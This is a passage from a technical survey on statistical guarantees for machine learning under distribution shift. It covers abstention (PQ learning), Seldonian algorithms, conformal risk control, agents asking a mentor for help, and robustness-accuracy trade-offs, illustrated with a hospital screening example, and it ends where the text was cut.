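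On corrupted handwritten digits from MNIST, accuracy rose from 88.1% with WOODS to 96.5% with SCONE, while in-distribution accuracy barely changed, from 97.9% to 97.8%. The share of unknown inputs accepted, here pictures of clothing, fell from 0.19% to 0.02%. On a harder task with 100 ImageNet classes, SCONE raised accuracy on noisy images from 44.5% to 65.3%, but the share of unknown inputs accepted also rose, from 10.5% to 27.1%.

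### A guarantee for any covariate shift

SCONE's proposition covers only small shifts. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves a guarantee that holds however far the inputs move. In its setting, called PQ learning after the training distribution P and the test distribution Q, the learner has n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q. The guarantee requires a covariate shift and a label rule from a known class of classifiers with VC dimension d.

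Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h from the class that makes no errors on the training examples.
2. Among the classifiers that agree with h on every training example, find the one that disagrees with it on the most test inputs that h still answers.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test inputs, abstain wherever they disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

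In the earlier example, the training points are odd-numbered and the test points are even-numbered. Suppose the class contains two rules that fit the training data, one that labels every even point 0 and one that labels every even point 1. Rejectron finds that the rules disagree on every even point, so it abstains on all of them.

The true rule always agrees with h on the training examples, so it is always a candidate in step 2. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the test inputs that it answers, the true rule would disagree with it there and the algorithm would not stop. Rejectron also never abstains on a training example, so it rarely abstains on new inputs from P. With probability at least 1 − δ,

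$$
\begin{aligned}
& Q\big[\text{answers and is wrong}\big]\le 2\varepsilon^*,\qquad P\big[\text{abstains}\big]\le\varepsilon^*, \\
& \varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.
\end{aligned}
$$

With n = 100,000, d = 1 and δ = 0.05, the limits are 6.3% for errors and 3.2% for abstentions. With d = 10, they rise to 20% and 10%. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the limits shrink as √(d/n), which is slower than the d/n rate of ordinary learning without label noise. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no algorithm can improve on this rate.

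In a second version of the theorem, an adversary who knows h may replace any of the test inputs. The adversary could find one input that h gets wrong and submit it thousands of times. A program that decides when to abstain without looking at the test inputs cannot defend against this, but Rejectron can detect the cluster.

The assumption about labels is the main limitation. If even the best classifier is wrong on a share η of the data under both distributions, no algorithm can guarantee a combined rate of errors and abstentions much below √η. For an η of 1%, that limit is about 10%. The hospital example is far outside this theory because the label rule differs between A and B, and even the best threshold at B is wrong for 31% of patients.

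### Can a model meet its limits by abstaining on everything?

On in-distribution data it cannot, because the second limit forbids it. On shifted data the answer depends on how far the inputs have moved. For any fixed rule about when to abstain,

$$
Q[\text{abstains}]\le P[\text{abstains}]+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).
$$

The total variation distance between the scores of all patients at A and at B is 0.19, so a program that abstains on 3% of patients at A can abstain on at most 22% at B, whatever the labels are. For the odd and even points the distance is 1, so the bound allows the model to abstain on everything, which is the right outcome.

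The objection is therefore correct for large shifts, and it is a reason to report how often the model abstains in the new setting, which can be measured without labels. It doesn't justify preferring a model that always answers, because that model would be guessing. Whether a hospital can accept the abstention rate depends on how many cases its doctors can take over.

The error limit counts errors as a share of all inputs, including those the model abstains on. If a model answers for only 10% of patients and the limit is 5%, half of its answers could be wrong. A hospital should therefore check a sample of the answered cases separately.

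A model may also abstain mainly for one group of people. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of commercial systems that classify gender from photographs of faces and are much less accurate for people with dark skin. They advise against PQ learning in such cases and recommend collecting more diverse training data or not using machine learning at all.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole test set

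Rejectron relies on a subroutine that finds the classifier with the fewest errors on any given data. For many simple classes of classifiers, no efficient subroutine is known. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) replaces it with a "reliable" learner, which has to avoid only one kind of error, such as false positives. Kalai and Kanade also prove that PQ learning is exactly as hard as reliable learning. PQ learning is probably hard even for rules such as "fever and cough and no rash", because an efficient method for these would also efficiently learn any rule of the form "this combination or that combination". Whether such rules can be learned efficiently is a long-standing open problem.

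Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, obtain efficient algorithms by making the decision coarser. Their learner looks at unlabelled test inputs and either rejects the whole test set or accepts it and returns a classifier. Each of these conditions must hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

- **Soundness:** if the learner accepts, the classifier's error rate on the test distribution is at most ε.
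- **Completeness:** if the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the learner accepts.

Soundness requires no assumption about the test inputs, but some classifier in the class must be correct on both the training and test distributions. Otherwise the error limit becomes a multiple of λ plus ε, where λ is the lowest sum of errors on the two distributions that any classifier in the class achieves, as in the domain adaptation bound. Klivans and colleagues prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable.

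One of their tests computes the average of every product of up to k features on the test inputs, and rejects the test set if any average is far from its value under the training distribution. If the averages match, any low-degree polynomial has nearly the same average on both distributions. The squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so polynomials that nearly agree on the training data also nearly agree on the test data. The learner can then fit a polynomial to the training data and use its sign as the classifier.

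The running time depends on the class and the training distribution. In the table, d is the number of features, and a halfspace is a rule that compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold.

| Class of classifiers | Distribution of training inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces with threshold zero | isotropic log-concave, such as a standard normal | polynomial in d/ε |
| All halfspaces, λ = 0 | standard normal | d^O(log 1/ε) |
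| All halfspaces | standard normal, or uniform on ±1 | d^Õ(1/ε²) |
| Decision trees of size s | uniform on ±1 | d^O(log(s/ε)) |
| Convex sets | standard normal | at least 2^Ω(d) |

The last row gives a lower bound for every algorithm. Without a shift, the time needed to learn convex sets to a fixed accuracy grows only like 2 to the power √d, apart from logarithms. Certifying performance on new data can therefore be much harder than learning.

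Completeness is a weak guarantee in practice, since no two hospitals have exactly the same patients. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) reports that the original algorithms could reject a test set because of a minuscule shift, and gives versions that tolerate some shift. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2024) gives learners designed to accept harmless shifts, and exponentially faster algorithms for logical circuits of constant depth. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to predicting numbers. It includes a polynomial-time algorithm for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, provided the training inputs are bounded and satisfy a condition on their moments.

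Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that rejecting a whole test set is not much easier than choosing which inputs to abstain on, if the learner must work for every training distribution. They convert any learner that rejects whole test sets into a PQ learner, which abstains on individual inputs.

A learner that rejects must have detected some difference between test and training inputs. The conversion uses this difference to build a weak test for single inputs, then combines many weak tests to divide the inputs into regions. In some regions the original learner accepts, so its classifier is safe to use. Other regions contain almost only test inputs, and there the new learner abstains. The remaining regions contain so few test inputs that errors there hardly matter.

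The known obstacles to PQ learning therefore apply to whole-set rejection too. Without assumptions about the training distribution, an efficient method even for halfspaces would solve the problem about combinations, which Klivans and colleagues still described as open in May 2026. However, they also found that a learner can PQ-learn halfspaces efficiently under any pair of distributions if it can request labels for inputs it chooses before it sees the test set.

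### Stopping partway through a task

An agent that takes a series of actions may meet unfamiliar conditions halfway through. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to this case. The learner sees the situations an expert faced and the actions the expert took in a training environment, but only the situations in a new one. For driving, the new data could be dashcam footage from another city, without a record of the steering.

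SeqRejectron follows one policy that fits the demonstrations and stops as soon as any of a small set of other policies that also fit would act differently. It guarantees that the chance of stopping in the training environment is at most ε, and that the extra cost compared with the expert in the new environment, up to the moment of stopping, is also at most ε. For deterministic policies, the number of demonstrations required grows like 1/ε² and with the logarithm of the number of candidate policies. It does not grow with the length of the task if the total cost of a run stays bounded.

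The guarantee does not cover costs after the agent stops, so it is useful only where stopping is safe. A car can often pull over, but a surgical robot cannot simply stop mid-operation.

### Asking for help before an irreversible mistake

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do and then carry on. At each step the agent has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product of these probabilities over T steps. Its regret is the mentor's chance minus its own.

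Most learning theory requires only that the average regret per step approach zero. That is too weak here, because a 0.1% risk of failure at every step becomes a 63% risk of at least one failure over 1,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues require the total regret to approach zero as the number of steps grows, while the share of steps on which the agent asks for help also approaches zero. The second requirement rules out an agent that always asks, which would have no regret but would never learn to work alone.

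They first prove that this is impossible in general. If the agent asks on a vanishing share of steps, its worst-case regret approaches 1, even with a mentor who is perfectly safe. Their positive result needs two assumptions:

- **Local generalisation:** if the agent copies what the mentor did in another situation, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between the two situations.
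- **Learnability:** the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn online. This means either a finite VC dimension d, with situations drawn from distributions that are not too concentrated, or a finite Littlestone dimension d, a stricter measure that allows an adversary to choose the situations.

The agent runs a standard algorithm that learns to imitate the mentor, asking for advice at random from time to time. Before it acts, it also looks for a similar earlier situation in which the mentor took the action it is about to take. If there is none, it asks. The imitation algorithm limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each one can be. With two possible actions and situations described by n features,

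$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}] &= O\Big(\frac{dL}{\sigma}\,T^{-\frac{1}{2n+1}}\log T\Big), \\
\mathbb{E}[\text{queries}] &= O\Big(T^{\frac{4n+1}{4n+2}}\Big(\frac d\sigma\log T+D^n\Big)\Big).
\end{aligned}
$$

D is the largest distance between any two situations the agent meets. A smaller σ allows the situations to be more concentrated, and σ does not appear in the Littlestone case. Plaut and colleagues extend the result to more than two actions.

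These rates are very slow when there are many features. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the bound on the share of steps on which the agent queries takes 64 times as many steps with one feature and about four trillion times as many with ten. These are worst-case bounds, so a real agent may become independent much sooner, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) lowers the bound on queries, from four trillion to about four million with ten features. It also covers agents that must earn rewards as well as avoid disaster, in environments where some actions have permanent effects. Under similar assumptions, the average gap between the agent's reward and the mentor's approaches zero, and so does the share of steps on which the agent asks for help.

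Both results compare the agent with its mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor may be careless too. The similarity check also has to reflect which differences matter. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a check that compared only sizes would still treat the two spots as alike, and the agent would not ask its mentor.

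## Can a finished model be tested against its requirement before use?

Many of the guarantees so far show that some minimiser, or a random mixture of stored models, is good, but they do not cover the model that a training run returns. Developers can avoid this difficulty by testing the finished model on examples kept out of training.

After training, the model is a fixed function. If hospital A's developers set aside a random sample of sick patients before they started, each of these patients is an independent trial with the same unknown chance of a miss. This is true for a model of any size, whether or not its training converged. A held-out test has to cover only the finished model, while a uniform-convergence bound has to cover every model that training might have picked, which made the VC bound useless for large networks.

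### How many patients a test needs

If a program misses more than 5% of sick patients, the chance that it finds all n sick patients in the sample is below 0.95ⁿ. For n = 59, that is 4.8%. So if a program finds all 59, the developers can conclude with 95% confidence that its miss rate is at most 5%. The test uses only sick patients, so if one patient in ten is sick, the developers need about 590 records.

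This smallest possible test often fails programs that meet the requirement. A program that misses 2% of sick patients finds all 59 only 30% of the time. A test on 311 sick patients can allow up to nine misses and give the same certificate, and the 2% program then passes about 90% of the time. A program that misses exactly 5%, as the threshold of 0.355 does at hospital A, fails either test about 95% of the time, so developers have to train for a miss rate below 5%.

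The 95% confidence means that a program over the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing, not that 95% of the programs that pass are within the limit. If all of a team's programs are over the limit, every one that passes is too. If the team tests 14 programs that are just over the limit, each on fresh patients, there is about a 50% chance that at least one passes. Developers who expect to test several versions can divide the 5% among them in advance.

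### A learning algorithm that may return nothing

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, build the test into the learning algorithm. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The designer has to ensure that

$$
\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta,
$$

where D is all the available data, a(D) is the model that the algorithm returns, and g measures the undesirable behaviour. For hospital A, g could be the miss rate minus 5%. The algorithm works in three steps:

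1. Split the data into two parts, D₁ and D₂.
2. Use D₁ to choose one candidate that performs well and seems likely to pass the coming test.
3. Use D₂ to compute an upper confidence bound on g. If the bound is at most zero, return the candidate. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

"No solution found" counts as safe, so an algorithm that never returned a model would satisfy the guarantee. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) therefore also requires consistency, meaning that if an acceptable model exists, the chance of returning one must approach 100% as data accumulate.

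Thomas and colleagues tested the design on records of 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting early university grades from nine entrance exams. Standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for the two groups within 0.05 grade points of each other, with about 95% probability. In a related task, predicting whether a student's average would exceed 3.0, they imposed five definitions of fairness with δ = 5% and ran 250 trials. The Seldonian algorithm kept unfairness within the limit in all trials, while each of two existing fairness methods broke at least one definition. The Seldonian algorithm needed enough data to return a solution, but its accuracy was not much lower than that of the other methods.

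A Seldonian algorithm was tested in 200 simulated trials of insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes. The requirement was that a new dosing policy must not increase low blood sugar. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that did, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never proposed such a policy, and kept the existing one until it had enough evidence for a better one, which took one to five months of simulated data.

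Some of these algorithms are only "quasi-Seldonian", because their confidence bounds rely on approximations such as Student's t-test. With few cases or very uneven losses, the true failure rate could exceed δ. An exact binomial calculation, like the one that gives 59, avoids this problem when each case either passes or fails.

### Tuning a threshold on held-out data

A Seldonian algorithm tests one candidate, but developers often want to choose a threshold for a model that is already trained. For each possible threshold, *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) tests the hypothesis that the risk is above the limit α. It uses held-out data, called calibration data, to reject as many of these hypotheses as it safely can.

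Testing more thresholds makes it more likely that an unsafe one passes by chance. To control this risk, developers can divide δ equally among the thresholds. With 20 thresholds and no misses, this raises the number of patients needed from 59 to 117. Alternatively, they can fix an order in advance, usually from the most cautious threshold to the least, and stop at the first failure. Each test can then use the full 5%, because the procedure can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one it reaches passes. The developers may then pick any certified threshold, even by comparing them on the same data, but if none passes, they have no threshold to use.

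Conformal risk control, from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, makes a weaker promise with less data. For a limit on misses, it picks the least cautious threshold that satisfies

$$
\frac{\text{misses among the } n \text{ calibration patients}+1}{n+1}\le\alpha.
$$

The extra 1 covers the worst case, in which the model misses the next patient. The proof requires the n + 1 patients to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, so the next patient is equally likely to be any of them. With α = 5%, 19 sick patients and no misses are enough.

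The method also requires that a more cautious threshold never increase the loss. The miss rate satisfies this, but the overall error rate does not, because lowering the threshold adds false alarms. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces the condition with stability, which roughly means that leaving out one case hardly changes the result. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) keeps the condition and gives a way to improve any valid method of this kind.

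### What each guarantee averages over

The two methods differ most in what "at most 5%" refers to. With 1,000 sick patients from hospital A and a fine grid of thresholds, they give:

| | Learn then Test, δ = 5% | Conformal risk control |
|---|---|---|
| Misses allowed among the 1,000 | 38 | 49 |
| True miss rate, averaged over calibration samples | 3.9% | 5.0% |
| Chance that the true miss rate is above 5% | 4% | 48% |
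| Typical false alarms | 41% | 36% |

Conformal risk control guarantees a miss rate of at most 5% on average over all the samples that the developers might have drawn. But they have only one sample, and nearly half of all samples give a threshold whose miss rate exceeds 5%, usually by less than two percentage points.

An experiment by Angelopoulos and colleagues on images of gut polyps shows the same spread. They set a 10% limit on missed polyp pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the miss rate averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Many individual splits therefore exceeded 10%, though some of the spread comes from the limited number of test images.

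| Method | Guarantee | Source of the randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Seldonian | with probability 1 − δ, the model meets the limit or there is no solution | all the data, for both training and testing |
| Learn then Test | with probability 1 − δ, every certified threshold meets the limit | the calibration data, with the model fixed |
| Conformal risk control | the expected loss is at most α | the calibration data and the next case together |

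*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, states the last row explicitly. In *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization*, Clarke and Stellato (2026) prove a result linking the two kinds of guarantee for the problem of deciding when to stop an optimisation program early. For most calibration sets of size c, the chance of success falls short of 1 − α by at most a term that shrinks like 1/√c.

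When applied to a miss rate, all three guarantees limit only the average over all sick patients, so a hospital that cares about a particular group has to test on enough patients from that group.

### Adding a margin for shift

All these tests assume that future cases come from the same distribution as the test cases. The simplest way to allow for a shift is to certify a stricter limit. As explained earlier, a miss rate can rise by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of sick patients. If that distance may be as large as 0.03, the developers have to certify 2% instead of 5%, which takes 149 sick patients without a miss. If it may be 0.05 or more, they would have to certify a miss rate of zero, which is impossible because no finite sample can rule out a very small miss rate.

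Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, develop the same idea for f-divergence balls. They work with prediction sets, which are ranges or lists of answers meant to contain the true one with a stated probability. For every distribution in the ball, the worst case equals an ordinary guarantee at a stricter level, which depends only on the divergence, its radius and the desired probability. The developers can therefore calibrate as usual, but at the stricter level. For a 5% limit on misses at hospital B, tested on patients from A, the numbers are:

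| What the developers assume about B's sick patients | Miss rate to certify at A | Sick patients needed, with no misses |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as at A | 5% | 59 |
| Total variation at most 0.01 | 4% | 74 |
| Total variation at most 0.03 | 2% | 149 |
| Total variation at most 0.04 | 1% | 299 |
| Total variation possibly 0.05 or more | 0% | no number is enough |
| χ² divergence at most 1.72 | 0.14% | about 2,200 |
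| KL divergence at most 0.5 | 0.00009% | about 3.5 million |
| Each score at most 1 lower | 5%, after lowering every score by 1 | 59 |

B's actual distance from A is 0.383 in total variation, so the developers can never certify the program for B under that assumption. The last row needs the fewest patients because the developers can test the worst case directly, by subtracting 1 from each test patient's score and counting the misses. The program still needs a low threshold to pass, so the false alarm rate remains high.

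Angelopoulos and colleagues also give a total variation bound for conformal risk control, but it sums the distances between the new case and every calibration case. With 59 patients at a distance of 0.03, the bound on the miss rate is 182%. When all the calibration patients come from A, the distance needs to be added only once, because the threshold is already fixed when the new patient arrives. The bound is then 8%.

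### Reweighting the test data

Under a pure covariate shift, importance weights can replace the worst-case margin. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) weight each calibration case by how much more common its inputs are in the new setting. If the weights are correct, the guarantee holds exactly in the new setting. When developers don't know the weights, they can train a classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones. If it gives an input a probability p of being new, the weight is proportional to p/(1 − p).

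Tibshirani and colleagues tested prediction intervals on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings, using 5,000 random splits of the data. The intervals were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time.

| Test data | Calibration | Intervals containing the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Not shifted | Ordinary | 90.2% |
| Shifted | Ordinary | 82.2% |
| Shifted | Weighted, true weights | 90.8% |
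| Shifted | Weighted, estimated weights | 91.0% |

As expected, weighting also made coverage vary more from split to split. The test was favourable to the method because the data had only five inputs and the researchers created the shift by resampling, so the label rule could not change.

Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the weights to conformal risk control. For a new patient with inputs x, the threshold has to satisfy

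$$
\frac{\sum_i w(x_i)\,L_i+w(x)}{\sum_i w(x_i)+w(x)}\le\alpha,
$$

where Lᵢ is 1 if the program misses calibration patient i and 0 otherwise. Take the earlier example in which most patients are young at A and old at B, with weights of 1/9 and 9. If A provides 100 sick patients, 90 young and 10 old, their weights add up to 100. For a new old patient, the left side is at least 9/109, or 8.3%, even if the program misses nobody. No threshold can meet a 5% limit, so the program has to flag every old patient at B. With 1,000 patients from A in the same proportions, that minimum falls to 0.9%. The method therefore becomes more cautious about kinds of patients that were rare in the test.

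*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) adapts the method to data that are not exchangeable, as when conditions drift over time.

### When the mix of groups changes

*Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) adapts the Seldonian design to populations in which some groups become more or less common. Its algorithms, called Shifty, assume that nothing changes within each group. If the developers know the new proportions, the safety test reweights the held-out data to match them. If they know only a range for each proportion, the test uses the worst mixture those ranges allow. If the candidate model fails on that mixture, the algorithm returns no solution.

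For example, suppose a program may miss at most 5% of sick patients, and it misses 2% of those under 65 and 10% of older ones. If 20% of sick patients are older, the overall miss rate is 3.6% and the program passes. If the share of older patients could rise to 40%, the worst-case rate is 5.2% and the program fails. In practice, the test also needs a margin for sampling error.

In tests with university entrance exams, Giguere and colleagues report that their models stayed fair after such a shift, unlike those from existing methods. *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, a replication study by Buchner, Schutte and colleagues, summarises a further claim, that the guarantees do not reduce accuracy when there is enough training data. The amount of data matters because a wider range of proportions makes the test harder to pass and "no solution found" more likely.

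### Planning around other vehicles

*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) applies robust conformal prediction to a simulated vehicle that must avoid two moving obstacles. The vehicle predicts where each obstacle will go, draws a region around each prediction and plans a path outside the regions. If the obstacles start to behave differently, regions calibrated on old data may be too small.

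The method first measures an observable feature of the new conditions, in this case the obstacles' average sideways speed. A generative model then produces synthetic prediction errors for those conditions, and the planner uses them to calibrate the regions. Because the synthetic errors may differ from real ones, the planner enlarges the regions by a margin that depends on a radius r. The guarantee holds if r is at least as large as the remaining difference between synthetic and real errors and the planner can find a path at every step, which it may be unable to do if the regions are too large.

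The researchers tested four versions in ten environments with increasingly large shifts, aiming for 90% coverage. The generative model had trained on five of the environments.

| Calibration data | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Old conditions | none | frequent safety violations when the vehicle planned only once |
| Synthetic, matched to new conditions | none | some violations when the vehicle planned only once |
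| Synthetic, matched | r estimated from test data | near-perfect safety, 90% coverage in all ten |
| Synthetic, matched | r from a mathematical bound | near-perfect safety, 90% coverage in all ten |

Replanning at every step reduced collisions even where coverage was poor, so a low collision rate is not evidence that the regions were valid. The environments also differed in only a few controlled ways, and four of the five new ones lay between environments in the training data. A new kind of behaviour that left the average sideways speed unchanged would be a harder test.

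### Who measures the shift?

Robust tests seem to require developers to assume what the tests are supposed to establish. Developers who have never seen data from hospital B cannot know that it is within 0.03 of hospital A's, and the certificate is void if it isn't. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that r cannot be known without prior knowledge. Where they have no data for the new conditions, they estimate r from the most similar conditions they have seen. Cauchois and colleagues call their own method for estimating plausible shifts heuristic.

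Unlabelled data from B can partly address the objection because they reveal changes in the inputs, but they cannot identify changes in the label rule. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) uses weights to correct for the input changes and a divergence ball to allow for changes in the label rule. The ball then has to cover only the label-rule changes, but its radius is still an assumption.

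Developers can also report how large a shift the test result covers, instead of choosing a size beforehand. If the program finds all 299 sick patients tested at A, its certified miss rate is 1%, so the 5% limit holds for any new population within a total variation distance of 0.04 from A's. Hospital B can compare that figure with what it knows about its own patients. The allowance is modest, and more testing at A could never raise it to 0.05.

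A test at B avoids the problem and requires no assumption about how the hospitals differ. To pass, the program must miss none of 59 sick patients from B, fewer than the 149 needed at A for a shift of 0.03. With the threshold of 0.355, it would miss about 15 of the 59 and clearly fail. However, the hospital may need months to collect confirmed diagnoses for the test, and it has to repeat the test when its scanners or patients change. Robust tests are most useful before those diagnoses exist, or where conditions change too quickly to collect them.

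## What does reliability cost in ordinary accuracy?

A program that has to work at hospital B needs a lower threshold, which causes more false alarms among hospital A's healthy patients. How much accuracy hospital A loses depends on the limit, the developers' data and model, and the shifts they guard against.

### The trade-off curve

The trade-off curve gives the lowest in-distribution risk that any model in the class can reach at each constraint level c:

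$$
P^\star(c)=\min_\theta\ R(\theta)\ \ \text{subject to}\ \ G(\theta)\le c
$$

Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, use the term "perturbation function" for the lowest ordinary loss achievable under a reliability limit c. This loss never rises as c grows, because every model that meets a tighter limit also meets a looser one.

The table shows two such curves. In both, the risk is A's error rate. The limit applies to missed patients at A in one curve and at B in the other.

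| Limit on missed patients | Error at A, limit at A | Price | Error at A, limit at B | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 15.9% | 0 | 15.9% | 0 |
| 10% | 16.8% | 0.38 | 31.1% | 1.01 |
| 5% | 20.6% | 1.32 | 37.2% | 1.51 |
| 2% | 27.1% | 3.61 | 42.8% | 2.33 |
| 1% | 31.9% | 6.60 | 45.4% | 3.08 |

The steepness of the curve is the rate at which ordinary accuracy falls as the constraint tightens, and it equals the constraint's multiplier, λ. At the optimum, ∇R = −λ∇G, so a small parameter change that lowers G raises R by λ times as much. At A's 5% limit, finding one more of every 100 sick patients means wrongly flagging about 3.6 more of every 100 healthy ones. Half the patients are sick, so the error rises by half of 3.6 − 1, or about 1.3 percentage points.

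This is the rate for a very small step. Tightening the limit from 5% to 4% adds 1.5 points of error at A and 1.6 at B, because both curves get steeper. The rate also doesn't show how much error the limit has added in total. The two rates at 5% are similar, but the limit has added 4.7 points of error at A and 21.3 at B. To find the total, developers also have to train a model without the constraint.

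The multiplier from the dual problem equals the slope only if the curve is convex. Hounie and colleagues assume the curve is convex for an ideal class of functions. In the cosine problem, the curve is not convex. Its slope at a limit of 0.6 is 0.75, but the dual problem gives a multiplier of 1.

The DALE results of Robey and colleagues give a rough measure of this trade-off on real photographs. DALE minimises the loss under attack while limiting the loss on unperturbed photographs, so it traces the same kind of curve with the objective and constraint swapped. Loosening its limit from 0.5 to 0.8 raised accuracy under attack by 1.7 points and lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.0 point. Loosening it again to 1.0 raised accuracy under attack by another 1.6 points but lowered ordinary accuracy by another 2.9, about three times the loss for each point gained.

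### Where the cost comes from

Some of the lost accuracy may be unavoidable because no model does well on both the original and the shifted data. Some may be lost because such a model exists, but the developers have too little data to find it or use a model class too simple to include it. The rest is lost by guarding against shifts that never happen.

All of these can occur at hospital A. The 21.3 points come from a conflict, since no single threshold suits both hospitals. A better score might reduce that conflict. If the developers have so few patients that they must train for 4% misses at B to be sure of at most 5%, A's error rises by 1.6 points. If they use the KL ball from the section on shift sets instead of the actual shift, A's error rises by 12.6 points to 49.9%, with no benefit at B.

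ColoredMNIST has the same kind of conflict. A classifier that uses shape instead of colour is ten points less accurate in the training domains, but it still works when the colours are reversed. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) argues that causal reasoning resolves such conflicts by making the goal accuracy under interventions, which here are changes of colour. That is a good reason to use shape, but the classifier is still ten points less accurate on data that keep the old colours.

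### Cases in which robustness and accuracy must conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that robustness and accuracy can conflict even with unlimited data. In their example, the label is +1 or −1, and one strong feature matches it 95% of the time. Each of d weak features equals the label times a small number η, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. A weak feature is nearly useless alone, but if η is 3/√d, the average of all d weak features has the same sign as the label 99.9% of the time.

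An attacker may change each feature by up to 2η, which is only 0.06 with 10,000 weak features. That is enough to make all the weak features look as they would for the opposite label, but it hardly changes the strong feature.

Suppose a classifier is right on 99% of ordinary data and the strong feature is wrong for 5% of inputs. Since the classifier errs on only 1% of inputs, it can err on at most a fifth of that 5%. On the rest, it must follow the weak features against the strong one. The attack makes inputs whose strong feature is right look exactly like the inputs whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier therefore follows the weak features on at least four fifths of them and gets those wrong. Its accuracy under attack is at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%.

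The conflict between robustness and ordinary accuracy is unavoidable, but the loss of ordinary accuracy is small in this example. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack. It loses about five points of ordinary accuracy and gains about 95 points under attack.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into ordinary error and boundary error. The boundary error is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that an attack can push across its decision boundary. Their training method, TRADES, adds a penalty on a smooth stand-in for the boundary error.

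They also give an extreme example in which inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the correct label switches after every interval of length ε. The most accurate classifier makes no ordinary errors, but an attack that moves inputs by up to ε can make it wrong on every input. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without the attack.

The loss of accuracy here comes from the size of the shift set. Moving an input by ε can take it to a point where the other label is correct. Developers who want correct answers at that point should not require the prediction to stay the same.

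### A conflict that comes from finite data

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, doubt that either example explains what happens with photographs. Attacks on photographs are normally too small for people to notice, so people classify both the original and the altered photograph correctly, and an accurate and robust classifier must exist. Tsipras and colleagues had considered this argument and noted that people are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore.

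Raghunathan and colleagues offer a different explanation, in which adding correct examples makes a model worse. Suppose the truth is y = 4x₁ + 0x₂, but the training data contain no information about either coefficient. A method that picks the smallest coefficients that fit the data will set both to zero. If we then add one correct example, with x₁ = x₂ = 1 and y = 4, the smallest coefficients that fit are 2 and 2. The first coefficient is closer to the truth, but the second, which was correct, is now wrong. If x₁ has a variance of 1 and x₂ a variance of 10, and the two are uncorrelated with mean zero, the average squared error rises from 16 to 44.

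Robust training adds altered copies of the training inputs, which can reduce ordinary accuracy. This loss disappears once the data determine every coefficient of the model. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy gap between robust and ordinary training shrank with more labelled photographs.

In their tests, Tsipras and colleagues found instead that robust training helped ordinary accuracy when there were few examples, most clearly on handwritten digits, and hurt it when there were many. Theoretical work by Min and colleagues, which Raghunathan and colleagues cite, may reconcile the two findings. For small perturbations, it predicts a gap that first widens and then closes as data are added.

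Unlabelled data are a cheaper remedy. In robust self-training, developers train an ordinary model, use it to label many unlabelled inputs, and then train a robust model on all the data. For linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabelled data, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this method eliminates the loss in ordinary accuracy caused by robust training. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, with the same limit on attacks as in the DALE tests.

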